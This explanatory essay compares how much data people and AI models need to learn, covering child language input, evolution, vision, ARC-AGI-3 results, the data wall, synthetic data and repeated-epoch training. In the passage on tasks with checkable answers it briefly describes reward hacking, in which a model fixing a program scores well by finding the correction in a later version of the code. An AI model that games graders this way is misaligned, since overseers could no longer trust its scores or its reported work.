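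For new tasks, the table uses a five-year-old as the human comparison. Frank argues that even children who hear little language can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game, and on his blog, Babies Learning Language, he picks GPT-3 as roughly the scale at which models begin to do something similar from a prompt. Of the text-only comparisons, this one is the most favorable to the company's claim, but even its highest estimate of the gap is below 100,000 times.

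The driving estimate is Patel's, and it depends heavily on whether childhood counts as training. Even after counting a teenager's 16 years of experience with the physical world, he finds that Waymo and Tesla needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times more data. Sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours, so counting only the 20 hours behind the wheel would multiply the ratio by nearly 5,000, to about 5 million to 50 million. The performance isn't equal here either, because driverless cars have to drive better than someone who has just passed the test before a company can put thousands of them on the road.

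Professional skills may be the most useful case for a business, because both the person and the model have already had general training. Patel points out that a student might work through a textbook problem once or twice. In reinforcement learning, where a model improves by trying problems and receiving a score, it may attempt each problem hundreds or thousands of times, and it also needs far more problems. This fits Smith's "thousands of times" for new tasks better than it fits the figure on the company's website.

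The ratio of data used by models to data used by people can understate how much more data models need to reach the same skill. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not been enough for models to do complex, open-ended work with one. The true ratio is even larger than these figures imply because the models have not yet reached the person's level.

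### How much of the figure survives for text

If we count only text, and leave out evolution and everything a person sees and touches, DeepSeek's larger model was trained on about 250,000 times as many tokens as BabyLM's 13-year-old took in. If 99% of the model's text went toward languages, facts and code that the 13-year-old doesn't know, and removing it wouldn't make the model worse at anything else, the ratio would still be about 2,500. If the share were 99.9%, the ratio would be about 250. Assuming that the text could be removed without harming other abilities is generous to the model, because text on one subject often helps with others. The gap would disappear only if all but one token in 250,000 were irrelevant to anything a teenager can do.

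The objection about unequal performance can plausibly reduce the company's figure by a factor of 100 to 1,000, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap. A ratio of 100,000 is a fair round estimate of the difference in how much text people and models receive, while a million is a stretch. For learning efficiency, a ratio in the thousands is easier to defend for most of what people do with language, though even that is far too high for grammar.

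## Does that comparison leave out evolution, the senses and learning after training?

The comparison counts only the words a person has heard and read. That ignores everything a child sees and touches, and treats a newborn's brain like a model with random parameters, even though evolution has already shaped it. The comparison also counts all of a model's training data, even when the task is new to both the person and the model. Correcting any of these problems would shrink the gap between them.

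### Evolution as earlier training

Animals can do many things before they have had time to learn them. A colt walks within hours of birth. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and pups raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents. The neuroscientist Zador (2019) used such cases in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* to argue that most animal behavior comes from the genome, with learning added on top.

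Zador describes two learning processes, one nested inside the other. Across generations, natural selection favors the rules for wiring a brain that lead to more offspring. Each animal then learns during its lifetime with the brain those rules built. A child has to learn her own family's faces, but she inherits circuits that are ready to learn faces, and Zador suggests that the brain's language areas speed up the learning of vocabulary and grammar in the same way. An artificial network starts from random parameters, so its training has to do the work of both processes. He proposes that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name for this training as "supervised learning".

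On this view, Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens should be compared with a childhood plus hundreds of millions of years of evolution, in which quadrillions of animals lived and died. Nobody can convert those lives into tokens, but almost any attempt would make people less efficient learners than Qwen3.

The usual reply is that very little of that experience can reach a newborn as knowledge, because it has to fit in the genome. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters. There are four possible letters, so each takes two bits, and the whole genome holds at most 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. (Zador rounds this up to one gigabyte.) A list of the brain's connections would be far longer. Picking out one neuron among 10^11 takes log₂(10^11), or about 37 bits, and Zador counts 10^14 connections:

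10^14 connections × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10^15 bits

That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, so the genome must contain compact rules that generate the wiring. Zador calls the genome's limited capacity the "genomic bottleneck".

Language models are also much larger than the genome. Their parameters usually take two bytes each, although engineers can compress them. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, compressed much of a 176-billion-parameter model to three bits per parameter to run it on limited hardware.

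| | Size | Multiple of the genome |
|---|---|---|
| Human genome, at most | 0.75 GB | 1 |
| 176 billion parameters at three bits each | 66 GB | 88 |
| Chinchilla, at two bytes per parameter | 140 GB | 187 |
| Kimi K2 (one trillion parameters), at two bytes | 2,000 GB | 2,700 |
| Full list of the brain's connections | 460,000 GB | 600,000 |

A model the size of the genome would have 375 million parameters, about as many as a mid-sized version of GPT-2, and much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain.

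A short description can still produce a skilled network, so size alone doesn't settle the question. In *Encoding Innate Ability Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2023), researchers from Zador's laboratory compressed the connections of artificial networks by several orders of magnitude. Before any further training, networks rebuilt from the compressed description could perform nearly as well as the fully trained originals. But these were narrow tasks, such as recognizing images, that evolution had a very long time to work on. Our evolutionary ancestors never encountered tax law or Python, and a newborn can learn any human language equally well.

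Evolution also had little time to work on language. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ by about 35 million single letters. Recording all these differences, with their positions, would take roughly 40 megabytes, and most probably have no effect on the brain. Zador himself thinks language and reason may have been fairly easy to evolve once the older foundation was in place.

Evolution therefore can't explain the gap by having stored the content of the missing text, but it could by having found a better way to learn. That would be encouraging for Flapping Airplanes. A learning method can be short, and the core code that trains a language model takes up well under a megabyte. If the brain's advantage comes from a similarly short method, a laboratory could use it without repeating hundreds of millions of years of selection. The laboratory would still have to find the method, which took evolution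 an enormous search. This objection leaves the gap in how much text each learner needs after birth almost unchanged, but the human figure doesn't include everything needed to produce a human learner.

Zador doubts that engineers will match human intelligence without copying the brain's structure. Using the same comparison as the company's name, he points out that an airplane flies faster than a bird but cannot dive into the water to catch a fish. He argues that human intelligence is a similarly specialized set of abilities, so only a machine built like a brain will match it. In 2019 he noted that no artificial network came near a four-year-old in language or reasoning. Language models have since far outdone four-year-olds at both without becoming much more like brains, although they needed trillions of tokens to do so.

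### How much a child sees

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who now works on models that learn from video, argues that text is the wrong thing to count. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. Each eye sends signals to the brain along roughly a million nerve fibers. If each fiber carries one byte a second, the child has received

57.6 million seconds × 2 million fibers × 1 byte = 1.15 × 10^14 bytes

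According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, LeCun puts all the text on the internet at about 10^14 bytes too, so a small child has seen as much raw data as the largest language model has read.

An earlier version of his comparison, which the data scientist Le (2025) recorded in *Model Distillation*, reached the stronger conclusion that the child receives 50 times as much data as the biggest models. It assumes ten bytes a second per fiber instead of one, and a text collection about a fifth as large. The lower rate is probably closer to the truth. Kristin Koch and colleagues (2006) recorded from guinea pig retinas and estimated that a human eye sends about 10 million bits a second, which comes to 1.4 × 10^14 bytes for two eyes over 16,000 hours.

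At about four bytes per token, the 33 trillion tokens in DeepSeek's larger model are about 130 terabytes of data, and the 133 million tokens of BabyLM's 13-year-old are about half a gigabyte. Including what the child sees in the first four years multiplies the child's total by about 200,000. If every byte were equally useful, this would close almost the whole gap.

Bytes of video and text are not equally useful, though. Most of what a child sees in one second is nearly the same as in the second before. LeCun accepts that video is redundant but considers this an advantage for self-supervised learning, in which a model predicts one part of its data from another. A model that predicts the next moment of a video can learn that objects fall and that a cup still exists when a hand covers it, but it can't learn the past tense of "go" or anything about the French Revolution that way.

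Today's leading models also learn from pictures. A commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that anyone who counts what a sighted person sees must also count a model's visual training data. That data could match what LeCun's four-year-old has seen, since a billion images at 100 kilobytes each come to 10^14 bytes.

The commenter also wants the comparison to include blind and deafblind people, who provide a better test of whether sight makes up for missing text. Erin Campbell, Robyn Casillas and Elika Bergelson (2024) compared the vocabularies of 40 children born blind with those of more than 6,500 sighted children. The blind children were about half a year behind on average, with wide variation, but used much the same kinds of words. Marina Bedny and colleagues (2019) found that blind adults even distinguish words about seeing,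 such as "peek" and "stare", in nearly the same way as sighted adults.

LeCun answers that blind children get their data through touch, according to IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*. Blind children do use touch in place of sight. When Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman told a blind three-year-old to "look up", she raised her hands, whereas sighted children in blindfolds raised their faces. But touch has far fewer nerve fibers than sight. Giulia Corniani and Hannes Saal (2020) estimated that about 230,000 fibers serve the skin of the whole body, and the two hearing nerves add about 60,000. A child born blind therefore has roughly an eighth as many fibers for sight, hearing and touch combined as a sighted child.

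At one byte a second each, those fibers would still deliver about 1.7 × 10^13 bytes by age four, or about four trillion tokens of text. LeCun can therefore reply that a blind child has plenty of data. But losing seven-eighths of the supposed training data delays vocabulary by only about half a year, so most of what the eyes send must be redundant or irrelevant, at least for learning language.

### Models trained on a baby's view

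Researchers have also tested the sensory argument directly by training models on video from cameras that young children wore on their heads. Wai Keen Vong and colleagues (2024) used 61 hours of recordings from one child aged six to 25 months. Their model learned to match video frames with the words adults were saying at the time. Given a word such as "ball" and four pictures, it picked the right picture 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. OpenAI's CLIP, which trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, scored 67%.

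The recordings covered only about 1% of the child's waking hours in that period, so the result shows that a standard method can learn the meanings of some words from a very small share of a child's experience. The test was easy in one respect, because its pictures came from the same recordings. On pictures of 64 kinds of object against plain backgrounds, the model scored only 35%, whereas a two-year-old who knows the word "ball" recognizes one in a shop or a picture book.

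It is unclear how much of this gap more video would close. In 2021 Emin Orhan estimated that the methods of the time would need between a million and a billion years of human-like visual experience to match people on ImageNet, a test of sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. Two years later he let the model size and image resolution increase along with the data, and his estimate fell to about 20,000 hours, close to the time a five-year-old has spent awake. The new estimate is also an extrapolation, from experiments with up to 5,000 hours of video, but it suggests that models may not need much more visual data than people do to recognize objects.

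More recent results are less encouraging. Bria Long and colleagues (2024) collected 493 hours of high-resolution video from children aged six months to five years. Models improved with more of this video, but they did worse than models trained on curated data, especially at visual tasks. Richer sensory data has also done little for language so far. When Chengxu Zhuang, Evelina Fedorenko and Jacob Andreas added images to the training text, their models learned word meanings faster, but almost only when they had very little text.

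The sensory objection is therefore strongest for seeing and moving, where a child has an enormous amount of data and a ratio based on text means little. For grammar, facts and reasoning in words, most of the gap remains.

### Learning from the prompt

In in-context learning, a trained model picks up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. How data-efficient this looks depends on whether we count only the tokens in the prompt, which may number just a few hundred, or also the trillions used in pretraining.

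Kalamang, a language spoken in Indonesian New Guinea, is a good example because it has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. Garrett Tanzer and colleagues (2023) built a test in which a model must translate it using a grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences. In 2024 Google put all of these, about 250,000 tokens, into the prompt of Gemini 1.5 Pro. The model translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that models got nearly all of the benefit from the translated sentences rather than the explanations of grammar. The model and the person may therefore have learned in different ways, but the model didn't need a thousand times more Kalamang than the person did.

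Where to start counting depends on what the ratio is for. A firm that rents a trained model doesn't pay again for its pretraining, and a developer can copy a trained model repeatedly, whereas every child has to start from the beginning. A scientist who wants to know whether a better training method exists has to count everything.

### ARC-AGI-3

The most thorough comparison of people and models on unfamiliar tasks is ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes games in which a player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and rely only on ideas that young children have, such as objects, symmetry and gravity. Each game introduces its mechanics in an easy first level and combines them in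 later ones.

The foundation tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public in San Francisco. Ten people attempted each game, and a game could be included only if at least two of them finished every level on their first try. So when the foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that some people solved each one. Many individual attempts failed. A successful attempt typically took about eight minutes.

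The score measures how many actions a player needs. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who finished it by their number of actions and takes roughly the middle one as the human baseline. A model's score for the level is

(human actions / model's actions)²

so a model that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and a cap limits the credit for beating the baseline. Because each action produces a new observation, the score is close to a direct measure of data efficiency from the first contact with a task.

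When the test came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. The table combines the scores on ARC Prize's *Results* page with those for the standard set-up. For the newer models, the standard set-up scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

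| Model | Standard set-up | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.95% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The two columns differ mainly in memory. In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. For the higher GPT scores, ARC Prize used software that also preserves the model's earlier reasoning between moves and condenses it when it grows too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that on one game where no leading model had got past the first level, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. People remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the higher scores are the fairer comparison with them, while the standard set-up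 is better for comparing models from different companies.

Frieder's system, for example, learns a game's rules by testing guesses with short series of actions. It writes confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts to files that it can read later. It scored 75.56% on a competition's public leaderboard without training on the test games.

Counting actions leaves out the cost of thinking. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $18,817 for a set of 55 games, or about $340 a game. The foundation paid people $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, or roughly $20 a game. The model needed less experience than a typical person but cost about 17 times as much per game.

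Developers may also have prepared their models for the test. The foundation suspects this happened with its earlier puzzles, because a Gemini model used the puzzles' number code for colors though the prompt hadn't mentioned it. The foundation keeps most of the ARC-AGI-3 games private and made them different from the public ones, which rules out simple memorization. These precautions can't rule out training on thousands of similar games, which any full count of the data should include. The cognitive scientist Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the result impressive but said nobody yet knows how robust the ability is, and expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

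Even with those doubts, the scores are hard to reconcile with Aidan Smith's estimate that models need thousands of times more data than people to learn a new task. For a short game with clear feedback, the best models now need no more data than people do. A result from a much smaller model hints that this kind of skill may not need trillions of tokens of text either. Faisal reports that a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2, the foundation's previous set of puzzles. The competition's winner a year earlier scored 24% with four billion parameters, though on a different selection of puzzles.

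In-context learning doesn't reduce the amount of data needed for pretraining, and it doesn't account for skills that take a person much longer than eight minutes to learn. An apprentice electrician learns for years, and what she learns on Monday changes how she works on Friday. A model can keep notes, as Frieder's does, but it has to reread them each time, and notes are a poor substitute for practice in skills such as handling tools. For this kind of learning, as with the robot arm that people can operate within hours, a gap of thousands of times is still plausible.

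## Is AI running out of data?

When Sequoia announced its investment in Flapping Airplanes, one of the reasons Cahn gave was that "there is only one Internet, and we've run out of it". Researchers use the term "data wall" for the point at which the supply of usable human-written text limits further pretraining.

The best-known forecast of when AI will run out of data comes from Epoch AI. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) originally predicted that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. In a 2024 revision, they changed their method and moved the date to 2028.

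### How much text there is

The revised estimate starts from the number of pages in Google's index, which the researchers put at about 250 billion. An average page holds 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes:

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

Allowing for the uncertainty in each figure gives a median estimate of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

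Epoch AI judged that between 10% and 40% of web text, after removing duplicates, is good enough for training. A model can train on good text a few times before the repeats stop helping, which increases the effective stock two- to fivefold. Keeping a fifth of the text leaves about 100 trillion distinct tokens, and counting them three times gives about 300 trillion, which is Epoch AI's central estimate of the effective stock. Its 90% range runs from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

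The 2022 forecast failed because it underestimated how much text was good enough for training. It assumed a roughly even mix of web text and curated sources such as books and scientific papers, which came to about 10 trillion tokens. Other researchers then found that models trained on carefully filtered web pages could be better than those trained on curated collections, and that repeating the data a few times did little harm.

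For demand, Villalobos and colleagues combined two projections. One extended the growth of training sets, which had been 2.4-fold a year and had brought the largest to about 10 trillion tokens by 2024. The other started from computing power. Chinchilla's rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter, and training takes 6 × N × D operations, so the best amount of text for a budget of C operations is

D = √(20 × C / 6)

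In the combined projection, training datasets reach the size of the entire stock of text in 2028, with an 80% range from 2026 to 2032. A training run would then take about 5 × 10^28 operations. Developers who train smaller models on more text, to make them cheaper to run, would reach the limit sooner. With five times the usual number of tokens per parameter, the projected date is 2027.

### Where things stand in late 2026

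Disclosed training sets are far smaller than 300 trillion tokens. Alibaba used 36 trillion in 2025 and DeepSeek 33 trillion in 2026. Reflection AI used 23.8 trillion for its first open-weight model, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). If the old growth rate had continued, the largest set would have reached about 58 trillion by 2026.

OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many tokens it used to train GPT-6 Astra, but the number can be roughly estimated from the computing power used. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10^27 operations. The formula converts that to about 58 trillion tokens, which happens to match the trend. The true number could be higher if OpenAI trained a smaller model on more text, or lower if much of the computing went to later stages of training.

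Fifty-eight trillion is about a fifth of Epoch AI's central estimate, so Cahn's claim was premature, although it looks better if the stock is really 100 trillion. The claim is also closer to the truth for good text. Beam was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, of which 13.7 trillion were distinct, so training used each distinct token about 1.7 times on average. Reflection AI could surely have found more web pages, so its decision to repeat text it had already selected suggests that good text runs short well before text in general.

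Training on the remaining text may also improve models only slightly. By the Chinchilla formula, going from DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens to the full 300 trillion would lower the loss by only 0.031, about as much as doubling Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens would have. This estimate goes far beyond the data used to fit the formula, but a laboratory could find more web text a poor investment long before the supply ran out.

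Villalobos and colleagues expected the stock of web text to grow by at most 10% a year. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown much faster, about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If the largest training runs grow at that rate, the amount of text they can use would grow by a factor of √2.5, or about 1.6, each year and pass 300 trillion tokens around 2030. New web pages are also less likely to be written by people. The AI Downside's *Model Collapse* (2026) cites a Pew finding that more than a third of the web pages published since ChatGPT's launch show signs of AI authorship.

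Running out of new data would slow AI progress but not stop it. A developer limited to 300 trillion tokens could still build larger models. Epoch AI calculates that this could bring gains equivalent to as much as a hundredfold increase in computing power before they level off.

Private messages and closed social networks hold perhaps another two quadrillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that using them would delay running out of data by only about a year and a half, and said it would gravely violate people's privacy. Paying for new writing on this scale isn't practical either. Ten million people typing all day would produce 70 trillion words a year, and their wages would come to hundreds of billions of dollars. Laboratories have instead looked for data from which models learn more per token.

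### Text written by models

Synthetic data is training data produced by a model or a program. Models can produce plenty of it, and by early 2024 OpenAI's were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day. The difficulty is producing data that another model can learn something useful from.

Microsoft's Phi models were an early success of training on synthetic data. In lecture slides on synthetic pretraining, Tramel (2026) describes Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters. About 40% of its training data was synthetic, and it beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on tests of mathematics and graduate-level science. Tramel also cites experiments in which rewording existing documents did no harm, but large shares of newly written textbook-style material made models worse.

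*It's All Training* (2026), a paper by a team that included many researchers at the company PleIAs, describes a more extreme experiment that used no ordinary web text. Models turned 58,698 Wikipedia articles into questions, reasoning and answers, producing almost 80 billion tokens. A model with 600 million parameters trained on this material came within 4.7 percentage points of Alibaba's similarly sized Qwen3 on multiple-choice tests, and within 0.7 points on open-ended ones. Qwen3 had trained on more than 200 times as many tokens.

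The Wikipedia passages came to only about 80 million tokens, roughly as much language as an average 13-year-old has heard. But the models that wrote the training data had learned from trillions of tokens, and some of that knowledge passed into what they wrote, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can learn from as little text as a teenager. The small model also did much worse than Qwen3 on tests of broad general knowledge. The method is a good way to transfer skills to a small model cheaply, but it can't show how to build the first capable model from little data.

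### What happens when models learn from models

In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues warned in *Nature* that language models can degrade when trained on text written by earlier models, a problem they called model collapse. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write replacement text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors.

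When models are trained on other models' output, rare facts disappear first. If a fact appears in one document in a million, a model that writes a million documents has a 37% chance of leaving it out, and a model trained only on those documents can't learn it. Common facts survive, so each generation's output becomes more uniform, and the errors of earlier generations accumulate.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that developers don't normally throw away their human text. They compared replacing the data in each generation with adding new synthetic data to everything that came before. In a simple statistical model, linear regression, replacement makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. When the data accumulates, the nth synthetic batch is only a small part of the total, and the error after n generations is at most

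1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

times the original. This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Small language models trained on children's stories behaved similarly, getting worse when the researchers replaced the data but not when they kept it.

So mixing in human data prevents the runaway decline. It doesn't make synthetic text as good as human text, as the same regression model shows after ten equal batches:

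| Training data | Error relative to one human batch |
|---|---|
| Ten human batches | About 0.1 |
| One human batch and nine synthetic, all kept | At most 1.55 |
| Only the latest synthetic batch | 10 |

The nine synthetic batches add no information here, because each comes from a model that learned only from the earlier ones. In practice, synthetic data helps when something else adds information, such as a stronger model, a reliable source document or a program that rejects wrong answers. Model-written text on the web often hasn't been checked in this way. DeepSeek filters out mass-produced pages to reduce the risk of model collapse, according to *DeepSeek-V4*.

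### Tasks with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning provides that check. A program called a grader often scores each attempt by testing whether the answer is right, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. Nobody has to write out a solution, which is why the method works so well for mathematics and programming.

Reflection AI generated more than 100 million attempts for Beam over four weeks, on about 10,500 chips. The model kept improving with more computing power, with no sign of a plateau. A pass-or-fail grade carries at most one bit of information, so the grades for 100 million attempts would fit in 12.5 megabytes. The model learns mostly from its own work, and the grades only help it select the best parts.

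The model must sometimes succeed at a task before it can improve, because it learns nothing if every attempt fails. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the business for an Epoch AI newsletter, and many wanted a success rate of at least 2% or 3% on each task.

The shortage then moves from text to good tasks, which typically cost between $200 and $2,000 each. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on such training material. At those prices, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and five million tasks. The interviewees' main worry about quality was reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. For example, a model asked to fix a program could find the correction in a later version of the code. Other work is hard to grade. A program can pass every test and still have a design that makes it hard to maintain, and legal advice and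 essays give a grader even less to check.

### Experts and archives

Companies also buy knowledge directly from the people who have it. In *A Stargate for Data*, willdepue estimates that AI labs already pay outside suppliers about $7 billion a year for data, and expects total spending to exceed $100 billion a year by 2030. *Feeding the machine* reports that investors and insiders roughly estimate spending at more than $10 billion a year.

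An expert can sometimes write a rule that replaces thousands of examples. *大模型竞争进入下半场* (姚, 2026), a report for China's Science and Technology Daily, describes a project by the data company Snorkel AI and the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center. Specialists wrote eight rules for labeling the records of patients with one type of cancer, and used 3,200 hand-labeled records to check and improve the rules. The resulting model was right 93% of the time. This approach works less well when experts can't put their judgment into words, and their time is expensive.

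Licensed archives supply edited text that the open web lacks. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI and Google were competing to secure such sources and sometimes paying for them. AI companies have since turned to old books, which they buy in orders of 1,000 to a million copies, according to *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, an article on the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体.

There are too few books to replace the web as training data. At 100,000 words each, a million books contain about 133 billion tokens, or 0.4% of DeepSeek's training set. Matching the whole set would take about 250 million different books, and Google counted only about 130 million in the world in 2010. Books are useful because they contain long, careful arguments and cover subjects that websites cover badly.

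### Where the Internet never had the data

Some fields would be short of data even if the web were ten times larger. Robotics is the clearest case, because people don't normally record the movements and forces involved in making coffee. Mecka AI pays ordinary people to wear sensors and film themselves doing everyday tasks like this, then sells the recordings to robot makers. Sequoia, which also backed Flapping Airplanes' effort to reduce the need for data, led Mecka AI's $60 million funding round.

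Laboratory science is often short of data because each result takes so long to get. Beam's training averaged about 41 attempts a second, while a biologist may have to grow cells for a week to test one idea. Biology does produce enormous amounts of some kinds of data, including millions of terabytes of DNA sequences a year, but a sequence alone doesn't show how a cell will respond to a drug.

Rare languages offer a cleaner test of the company's idea, because they have some text but not much. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *Arkios*, trained a billion-parameter model on English and Nepali. They could find only 4.18 billion distinct tokens of public Nepali text, compared with 342 billion of English. On matched four-choice reading questions, the model scored 31% in Nepali and 39% in English; guessing would score 25% in either language.

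The training run cost about $2,500, so computing power was hardly the obstacle. Regmi and colleagues want to collect more Nepali text before they build a bigger model. Yet BabyLM estimates that a child hears about 100 million words by the early teens, or roughly 170 million of Arkios's tokens. The public Nepali text is about 25 times that, so a model that learned language as efficiently as a child would already have more than enough.

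Even a language with over a billion speakers can be short of text. According to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026), Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, and Beijing plans to build national AI datasets by 2028.

Data on firms' private processes is harder to get. An insurance company may have a thousand past claims of some unusual type, and the reasons for many of its decisions may exist only in the heads of the staff who made them. willdepue argues that no amount of data efficiency can replace information that nobody has recorded. That is right, but new employees don't have a complete record either. They learn by watching, asking questions and making mistakes. A reader of the essay suggests that models could learn the same way inside the firm, without the firm handing its data to an AI laboratory. The models would have to learn from few examples for this to be practical,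 since a single office doesn't produce many.

### Would a thousand times less data make AI a thousand times easier to deploy?

The founders made a broad version of this case at AI Ascent, a conference that Sequoia's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026) dates to April 20. They argued that a model 1,000 times more data-efficient would be 1,000 times easier to deploy. Data is only one of the costs, so this argument has the same weakness as Smith's million-fold version, which TBPN Digest reported in January.

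How much cheaper deployment becomes depends on data's share of the cost. Suppose that share is s, and a new method needs k times less data. The total cost then falls by a factor of

1 / (1 − s + s/k)

Computer engineers use the same formula, called Amdahl's law, to work out how much faster a program becomes when they speed up one part of it.

| Data's share of the cost | Saving at 1,000 times less data | Saving at a million times less |
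|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 9.9 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 91 times | 100 times |
| 99.9% | 500 times | 999 times |

As a rough example using prices from Barber and Denain, suppose a firm wants to train a model to use a complicated office program. It buys 1,000 tasks at $1,000 each and spends $2,400 per task on computing, an estimate they cite from the start-up Mechanize. A realistic copy of the program for practice costs another $300,000. The total is $3.7 million, of which the tasks account for 27%.

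If the model could learn from a single task and the computing fell in proportion, the total cost would drop to about $303,000, a twelfth of the original, and nearly all of that would be for the copy of the program. If the model instead needed just as much computing to get a thousand times more out of the one task, the firm would save only 27%. Smith suspects that data-efficient models may be larger, which makes the second case worth taking seriously. Neither total includes the cost of the engineers who connect the model to the firm's systems.

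Testing needs data too. To be 95% confident that a model makes mistakes on fewer than 1% of cases, a firm has to test it on about 300 cases and find no errors. That number doesn't depend on how the model learned. A model that used to need 10,000 training examples might now need only ten, but the firm would still need 300 more to test it, so its total need for data would fall only about 33-fold.

The argument is stronger if it is about how many deployments become possible. A firm with 500 records can't use a method that needs 100,000, however cheap computing is, but it could use one that needs 100. Suppose that each tenfold increase in the data required cuts the number of firms with enough data to a tenth. Reducing the requirement a thousandfold would then let a thousand times as many firms use the method, though each would still have to pay for engineers and testing.

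## How much more can known methods get out of the same data?

Several research groups have fixed the amount of training text and increased computing power to see how much more a model can learn. Their results matter to laboratories that have run out of new text and to firms that never had much. The best public result for training a language model from scratch is about 13 times as data-efficient as ordinary training, or 16 times on benchmarks. Flapping Airplanes estimates that people are at least 100,000 times as data-efficient as models.

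### Reading the same text again

The simplest way to spend more computing power on a fixed dataset is to train on it repeatedly. One full pass through the data is an epoch. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with between 10 million and 9 billion parameters, for up to 1,500 epochs. At first a repeated token was worth almost as much as a new one, but its value fell with each repeat. They fitted a formula that converts repeated text into the amount of fresh text that would have the same effect:

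effective data = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, and R is the number of repeats, which is one less than the number of epochs. R* is a fitted constant of about 15 that sets how quickly repeats lose their value. The effective data then takes the place of D in the Chinchilla formula. For a dataset of 100 billion tokens, it comes to:

| Epochs | Tokens processed | Effective data | Value of the last epoch compared with fresh text |
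|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 billion | 100 billion | 100% |
| 4 | 400 billion | 372 billion | 85% |
| 16 | 1.6 trillion | 1.05 trillion | 38% |
| 40 | 4 trillion | 1.49 trillion | 8% |
| No limit | No limit | 1.6 trillion at most | 0% |

Repeating a dataset can therefore make it worth at most 16 times as much as a single pass. There is good evidence that four epochs are worth nearly as much as the same amount of new data. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens had a final loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for a single epoch on 178 billion distinct tokens.

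The figure for forty epochs is optimistic because the formula assumes that repeating data never does harm. A model trained on the same text too many times overfits, which means that it starts to memorize the text and its loss on new text rises. Some of the models that Muennighoff and colleagues trained for 44 epochs got worse midway through training and ended with a much higher loss than the formula predicts.

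Larger models overfit sooner. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, gave models of different sizes the same billion tokens. A model with 127 million parameters did best after about 15 epochs, and one with 2 billion after fewer than four. In a separate set of experiments, 21 of the 80 repeated runs that had a matching single-epoch run ended with a worse loss than it did, which the 2023 formula cannot represent. Chai and Xiong fitted a different one, for the loss that repetition adds compared with the same quantity of fresh text:

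extra loss = 0.02 × (R × N / U)^1.07

N is the number of parameters, and the loss is in bits per byte of text. If the amount of distinct text, U, is fixed, a model ten times larger has about twelve times the loss penalty for the same number of repeats. When the distinct text grew in proportion to the model, the best number of epochs stayed at about four for web pages and was closer to three for computer code, which is more repetitive.

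The order of the repeats matters too. Training on each portion of the text many times in a row, instead of returning to it after going through the rest, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. That is a large increase, since a small model's loss in these experiments was only a little over one bit per byte.

Chai and Xiong trained without weight decay or dropout, two standard protections against overfitting. Their low epoch counts therefore show how quickly a model overfits without them. Other researchers have found that such protections make a large difference.

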